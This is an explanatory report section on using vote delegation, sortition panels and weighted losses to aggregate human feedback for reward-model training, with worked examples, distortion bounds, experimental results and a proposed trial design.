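Viscous democracy, which Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2011, keeps one delegate per person but reduces a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. If α is the fraction of the weight kept at each step, a final delegate's weight is the sum of α^d over everyone they represent, including themselves, where d is the number of times that person's vote was passed on. For example, if Chen delegates to Bo, Bo delegates to Ada, and α = ½, Ada's weight is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 instead of 3. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary delegative voting, while delegated votes count for nothing when α = 0.

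Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which an intermediate value is best. Each of six final delegates is right 80 per cent of the time and has four direct followers. Three others are right half the time, and each is at the end of a chain of 30 people.

| α | Weight of each of the six | Weight of each of the three | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 94% |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 55% |

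At α = 1, the three judges who are no more accurate than chance have 90 of the 120 votes. At α = 0.4, the group is as accurate as it would be with log-odds weights, which would give those three no weight. This result depends on the worse judges having the longer chains. Viscosity does not take skill into account, so it would reduce the best judges' influence if they were at the end of the long chains.

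In simulations with 100 voters, Armstrong and colleagues found that viscosity usually helped when voters were right more than half the time on average, and could raise accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent. In that case, a low α lets more voters affect the result. When voters were mostly wrong, ordinary delegation was usually best, because a few powerful delegates were more accurate than a broad vote.

Viscosity breaks the principle of one person, one vote, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that this may rule it out where equality is essential. Giving a third-hand opinion less weight wrongs nobody if annotators' labels are evidence about a fact. But if annotators have authority over a moral question, Chen has lost three quarters of a vote by trusting Bo, and people with little time to judge would lose the most.

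It also does little about the kind of concentration seen in the Pirate Party and the DAOs. Suppose all the followers in the example with weights of 55 and 5 delegate directly, and α = ½. The weights become 28 and 3, and the nine smaller delegates have 27 between them, so the largest delegate still decides every vote alone. If the 54 followers formed a single chain instead, the delegate at the end would have a weight of only 2.

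Grossi and Nitsche, in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, argue that long chains need no penalty. On LiquidFeedback, anyone along a chain can vote directly, which stops the votes delegated to them from passing further up the chain. If everyone votes with probability p, a delegate who votes can expect to cast the sum of (1 − p)^d votes over themselves and all their followers, where d is the number of delegation steps from each person to the delegate. This is the formula for viscous weight with α = 1 − p, but every vote cast still counts in full. If people vote half the time, a delegate with 10,000 followers in one long chain can expect to cast about 2 votes, compared with 5,001 for a delegate with 10,000 direct followers. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) develops a measure of this kind that a platform could use to monitor power while a decision is under way.

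Delegated votes would naturally fade along a chain in the same way if annotators judged some items and delegated the rest. If each annotator either always judged or always delegated, a long chain would deliver all its votes every time.

Grossi and Nitsche also warn that a penalty on passing votes along may increase concentration. With α = ½, Chen's vote is worth a quarter if it reaches Ada through Bo and a half if Chen delegates to Ada directly. Annotators who want their votes to count for more would therefore delegate directly to whoever they expect to make the final judgment instead of to a colleague they know, which is how super-voters gain their followers.

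## Training on delegated feedback, and the alternatives

Caps, second delegates and fading votes all change how much weight each final delegate has. The developer still has to use those weights to train a reward model, and consider whether a simpler way of weighting feedback would work as well.

### The weighted training loss

In standard training, every comparison adds one term to the Bradley–Terry sum. With delegation, the developer multiplies each term by the number of people the label counts for:

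Sum over all comparisons of w × log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output))))

Here w is the final delegate's weight on that comparison. It can vary between items because an annotator may have thirty followers on medical prompts and none on legal ones. If w is always 1, this is the standard objective.

Suppose Ada has a weight of 3 and prefers output A, and Emil has a weight of 2 and prefers output B. The reward model fits these labels best when it scores A higher than B by ln(3/2), about 0.41. It then predicts that 60 per cent of people prefer A, as it would from five separate labels, three for A and two for B.

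A further adjustment is necessary if delegates label different numbers of items. If Ada labels 100 items and Emil 600, Ada's labels have a total weight of 300 and Emil's 1,200, although Ada represents more people. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, average each annotator's losses before applying the weight:

Sum over annotators j of w_j × (average loss over j's comparisons)

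Ada and Emil are then weighted 3 to 2. Sana and colleagues also divide each batch of training data by its total weight, so that a batch of heavily weighted labels doesn't change the model more than other batches.

Delegation changes whose labels count and how much, but not how the reward model turns disagreement into a single score, so the known faults of that step remain. Halpern and colleagues describe one of these faults, sensitivity to near-copies. In the earlier example of five annotators, B came first with a Borda score of 70 against 60 for A. If the language model had also produced three slightly reworded versions of B, and annotators split evenly between the versions, B's score would fall to 58 and A would come first. The winner depends on how many versions the model happened to write, regardless of who judges them.

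Another fault arises because a reward model scores all outputs with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank an output above one that every annotator prefers, because ranking that pair wrongly lets it fit the rest of the data better. Delegation could make this more common on neglected topics. If the delegates with the most voting weight mostly judge medical prompts, the model will fit those prompts better than others.

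### How much honest labels can lose

A label shows which output someone prefers but gives little information about how much the choice matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result when every annotator is honest. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and the probability that they choose one output over another is given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to λ times the difference in utility. A higher λ means that people's choices follow their utilities more closely. At λ = 5, someone whose utilities differ by 1 chooses the better output 99 per cent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 does so 62 per cent of the time. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility that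 the method achieves.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below (λ/2)(1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)). Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training is at most the square of this number, provided that training doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point. The table gives both bounds as shares of the best possible average utility.

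| λ | Most that any method can guarantee | Proven guarantee for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

Standard training may do better than its proven guarantee, but Gölz and colleagues also show that it can't match the best possible guarantee. For large λ, its distortion is at least about λ, which is twice the unavoidable amount.

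The proof of the unavoidable loss uses a population like this one. Out of 100 people, 20 have a food allergy, and only output A mentions the ingredient they must avoid. The 20 get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from any other output. The other 80 find the warning slightly tiresome, and get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other output. At λ = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the other outputs. The 20 have ten times as much at stake as the 80, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Since there are four times as many people in the other group, the two groups' preferences cancel out. Every output gets the same score, although A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08.

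The loss can be much larger if the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require. Suppose, again with λ = 5, that 97 of 100 people have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for outputs A, B and C, and the other three have 0, 1 and 0. In a direct comparison, A beats B 71 per cent of the time. Against C, however, B wins 3.6 per cent of the time and A only 3.2 per cent, because the three almost always choose B over C. If the data contain 200 times as many comparisons with C as between A and B, the reward model scores B above A. A model that almost never produced C at the start can't move far towards it, so it moves to B. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas A would have given 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with λ. They leave open how large it gets when outputs appear in the comparisons as often as the starting model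 produces them.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without that restriction. A developer could use it with delegated votes by calculating the win rates from the weighted labels.

### Whether new weights could repair the loss

In the allergy example, weights unrelated to how much people care leave every win rate at one half. Weights help only if they carry information the labels lack. If each of the 20 counted twice, A would win 58 per cent of its comparisons and come first. But the developer can't tell from the labels who the 20 are, or whether the strong feelings are for A or against it.

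Delegation might supply this information. Some of the 80 may think that people with allergies should decide what an answer says about allergens. If 30 of them delegated to members of the 20, A would win 69 per cent of the time. But if they delegated to others who find the warning tiresome, A would still win only half the time.

Delegation might even remove information the developer would otherwise have. People who hardly care about a comparison are more likely to skip it. If half of the 80 did so, A would win 58 per cent of the time without any weighting. If the same 40 instead delegated to people who share their mild dislike, the win rate would return to 50 per cent.

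A more direct fix is to collect more information from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can, under certain conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and that response times carry some information about how strongly people feel. A delegate who labels many items reveals a good deal about the strength of their own preferences but nothing about how strongly their followers feel.

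Losses in practice may be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the result against the ratings. Nash learning produced one mix of coffees for everyone. The worst-served of six overlapping groups had a distortion of 1.28, which means it got 78 per cent of the utility of its own best mix. An untrained mix with equal shares of each coffee did better by this measure, at 1.12, because training for the whole population had made several groups worse off. When the mix could depend on which groups a person belonged to, the worst group's distortion fell to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues didn't test standard reward-model training, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among the possible answers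 to a prompt. Still, where a chatbot can reasonably give different people different answers, the developer may not need to settle their disagreement by voting.

### Experiments with delegation between models

Sakai and colleagues ran an experiment in which the voters were 16 groups of answers from one language model. On the 8,099 questions where no answer had the support of 12 or more groups, delegation was right 30.2 per cent of the time and a majority vote 28.0 per cent. Delegation was right on 366 of the 551 questions where only one of the two methods was right.

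Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for delegation to overturn a majority. For each side, divide the weight its members pass on by the weight they keep, and multiply by the share of the passed weight that goes to the other side. Call the result the side's leakage. The minority wins if

number of voters × (majority's leakage − minority's leakage) > majority's lead in votes.

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated reasoning, and more than half of the weight they passed on went to the six. The majority's leakage was 1.33 and the minority's was 0.99, so the left side of the formula is about 5.4. This is more than the majority's lead of four votes, and the six won, as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that all the voters on a side behave alike, but it predicted the winner on 96.5 per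 cent of the harder questions where one of the two most popular answers won.

The condition means that a minority of annotators can overturn a majority whose members are unsure of themselves and trust the minority's judgement. But a wrong answer can still win if its supporters are more confident. On an engineering question that split fourteen groups evenly, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, so they kept more of their weight and won.

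The main results omit an important baseline, a vote that gives unsure groups less weight without delegation. This might have done equally well, since the whole gain came from adjusting how much weight each group kept.

Two earlier experiments used delegation between classifiers. *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* trained 350 classifiers on successive portions of data. After each portion, the least accurate classifiers passed their weight to more accurate ones, preferably those with little weight so far, until ten remained. With settings chosen for accuracy, the ten were more accurate than the full group on three of eight datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. The largest gain was in detecting spam, where accuracy rose from 86.0 to 90.9 per cent with a fifth of the training computation. AdaBoost, a standard method that trains classifiers one after another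 to correct earlier mistakes, used less computation than delegation and was more accurate on all eight datasets when it used decision trees. When it used linear classifiers like those in the delegation experiment, it was less accurate than delegation on two datasets.

Blair, Armstrong and Larson (2024), in *Liquid Ensemble Selection for Continual Learning*, used delegation to decide which classifiers should learn. Eight small neural networks had to read handwritten digits rotated to five different angles, one angle after another. Networks trained this way tend to forget earlier angles. At each step, the two networks that were improving fastest learned from the new data, while the others delegated to networks improving faster than themselves. Different networks came to specialise in different angles, and all eight voted in the final test.

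| Voters | Task | With delegation | All voters, no delegation | A strong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 groups of answers from one language model | Multiple-choice questions | 42.2% | 40.7% | None tested |
| 350 classifiers, reduced to 10 | Detecting spam | 90.9% | 86.0% | 93.4%, AdaBoost with decision trees |
| 8 neural networks | Reading rotated digits | 74.8% | 59.4% | 95.4%, a method that stores old examples |

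Among methods that don't store old examples, the best alternative to delegation scored 70.8 per cent on the rotated digits. Both methods' scores varied by seven to nine points between runs, so delegation's lead is uncertain.

These experiments show that delegation can work as a technical device, but the reasons it worked don't carry over well to people. Blair and colleagues' networks benefited because learning something new made them forget what they knew, whereas a pharmacist doesn't forget medicine by labelling legal prompts. A program assigned the classifiers' delegations based on accuracy on examples with known answers. Annotators choose delegates on incomplete information, may prefer someone popular to someone accurate, and can mislead each other for gain. They also have a stake in the outcome, which classifiers don't, so removing 340 people from a vote on how a model should discuss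 abortion needs a justification other than higher accuracy.

### Choosing a panel by lot

Sana and colleagues tested an alternative based on sortition, the method of choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery within quotas. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models that records who gave each rating. The researchers set quotas for seven traits, including age, education and religion, to match the adult population of the United States. They then chose a panel of 145 people by a lottery that met the quotas and made the lowest chance of selection that anyone had as high as possible.

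They trained one model on only the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on everyone's, with each person weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery. The weighted loss is the second formula above, with the chance of selection in place of the number of people represented. It equals the average of the panel's loss over all the panels the lottery could have drawn.

The researchers judged the models against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about the clauses. At the largest size trained, 8 billion parameters, the panel's version beat the version trained on everyone's unweighted comparisons 61.8 per cent of the time. The weighted version beat the unweighted version 52.0 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 50.6 to 53.4.

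The gap between these two results is puzzling because the weighted loss is the average of the panel losses. If better representation explained the panel's success, weighting should have achieved most of it. Repetition may explain the gap. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model made about 20 passes through its small dataset, while the model trained on everyone's comparisons made two. A model trained on comparisons from 230 people, a subset PRISM marks as representative of the United States, made about 12 passes and came second. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps and found the same ranking with narrower gaps, but the panel's model still made about 12 passes. They also drew only one panel for the main test, and only 56 of its 145 members came from the United States.

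The comparison between the weighted and unweighted versions is therefore better evidence about representation, and it shows a small benefit. This benefit may come partly from averaging each person's losses, which the unweighted version did not do. For delegation, the result suggests that moderate changes in annotators' weights may have only a small effect on the finished model, so a trial would have to be large to detect it.

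### Public input on written rules

The constitution in that test came from Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. According to Sana and colleagues, its participants were broadly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

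In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar exercise that began with answers instead of rules. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank model answers to contested prompts. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and revised some passages of the Spec.

Such exercises reach people who would never work as annotators, and each one can guide the training of many models. But participants have little influence on how a model applies a broad rule to a particular prompt, and somebody has to reduce 1,127 statements to 75 clauses. Each person also cast only about 38 votes on average, and each statement received about 34, so the measured support for a typical statement could easily be off by eight percentage points. If participants could delegate their votes on the statements they never reached, more people would have a say on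 each one. But the estimates of support would be no more precise, because delegated votes would only repeat judgements that other participants had already made.

### The methods compared

Besides sortition and written rules, the main alternative to delegation is to weight annotators by their estimated reliability.

| | Cost | Accuracy on factual questions | Representation on contested questions | Resistance to manipulation |
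|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Fewer labels, but annotators need time and information to choose delegates | Higher if a few people know far more and others can tell; lower if votes concentrate | People choose who judges for them, but only within the pool | Weak, because a few heavy delegates are worth bribing or impersonating |
| Representative panel or weights | Recruiting to quotas is expensive; weighting existing labels is cheap but needs personal data | No direct effect | Matches the population on the chosen traits, but not necessarily in opinions | Good for panels, since nobody can collect followers; weights reward false claims to a scarce trait |
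| Reliability weights | Test items or repeated labels | Highest, if mistakes are independent and the estimates are good | Poor, because a minority's views can look like errors | Moderate, since annotators can pass the tests and lie elsewhere |
| Public input on written rules | One ballot can serve many models | Little effect | Open to people outside the pool, but only on general principles | Moderate, since organised groups can flood an open ballot |

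No method in the table is best in every column, and the choice depends largely on what the judgements are for. For factual questions, reliability weights use the same information about skill that good delegation needs, but don't rely on annotators to act on it. Delegation has an advantage when annotators know things about each other that tests don't reveal. For contested questions, a representative panel is simpler and harder to manipulate. Delegation adds consent, since a panel member who matches Chen's age and religion may hold views that Chen would never have chosen to support.

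Developers can also combine the methods by giving each annotator a representative weight to delegate instead of a single vote. A final delegate's w in the training loss is then the sum of the starting weights of everyone they represent. If the developer gives an underrepresented group 30 per cent of the starting weight, its members keep control of that share when they delegate, although fewer people may use it.

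### A trial

None of the experiments described here shows whether human annotators who can delegate produce a better model for the same money. A trial could test this with 800 annotators, recruited the way a labelling company would and randomly divided into four groups of 200, each made up of eight panels of 25. Everyone in a panel would have a vote on every item the panel received, so there would always be a vote to delegate.

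Each annotator would work for 500 minutes, at about one comparison a minute.

| Group | Who judges | What happens to the other votes | Items per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges | All 25 | – | 500 |
| Half judge | A random half, drawn separately for each annotator and item | They go unused | 1,000 |
| Delegation | The same | They pass to delegates | 960 |
| Weighted half | The same | They go unused, but judges have different weights | 1,000 |

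The delegation group would have fewer items because each member would spend 20 minutes choosing delegates. Members would read their colleagues' qualifications and a few sample judgements with reasons, then name two delegates for each topic: medicine, law, programming, political controversies and tone. A vote on a factual topic could pass along a chain of delegates, but a vote on a contested topic could go only to the two people named. Judges in the weighted group would have reliability weights on factual topics and representative weights on the rest.

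No delegate could cast more than 5 of the 25 votes on any item. Two delegates at the cap would have 10 votes between them, so they could not outvote the rest unless many votes went unused. A vote above the cap would go to the follower's other delegate if possible. At $20 an hour, the labelling would cost about $133,000.

The researchers would train the same starting model on each group's labels with the weighted loss, several times over, and would match the number of passes through the data as well as the number of training steps. They would then measure the following:

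- **Accuracy:** how often the weighted vote, and then the trained model, is right on hidden items with known answers, with separate results for items where a common misconception points to the wrong output.
- **Service to delegators:** how often delegates choose what their followers would have chosen, using the blind checks described earlier on 5 per cent of delegated items.
- **Quality for the public:** how a separate, representative sample of people rates the four models' answers from 0 to 10. Ratings show how much people care, so the researchers could estimate the distortion and find the worst-served group.
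- **Concentration:** the largest weight, the effective number of judges and the share of votes that go unused.
- **Resistance to manipulation:** how far the votes move in a later round if two members of a panel secretly receive a bonus for promoting something harmless, such as bullet points.

The most informative comparison is between delegation and the group in which half the annotators judge each item and the other votes go unused, because both collect about 12 labels per item. If delegation beats only the group in which everyone judges, it probably did so by spreading the same work over twice as many items, which a developer can do without delegates. If it beats the half-judging group but not the weighted one, annotators' choices of delegate add something, but the developer could do as well with weights it calculates itself.

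The public sample would have to be large. The researchers would need about 5,000 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 52 per cent preference for the delegation model's answers, the size of the effect that Sana and colleagues found for weighting.
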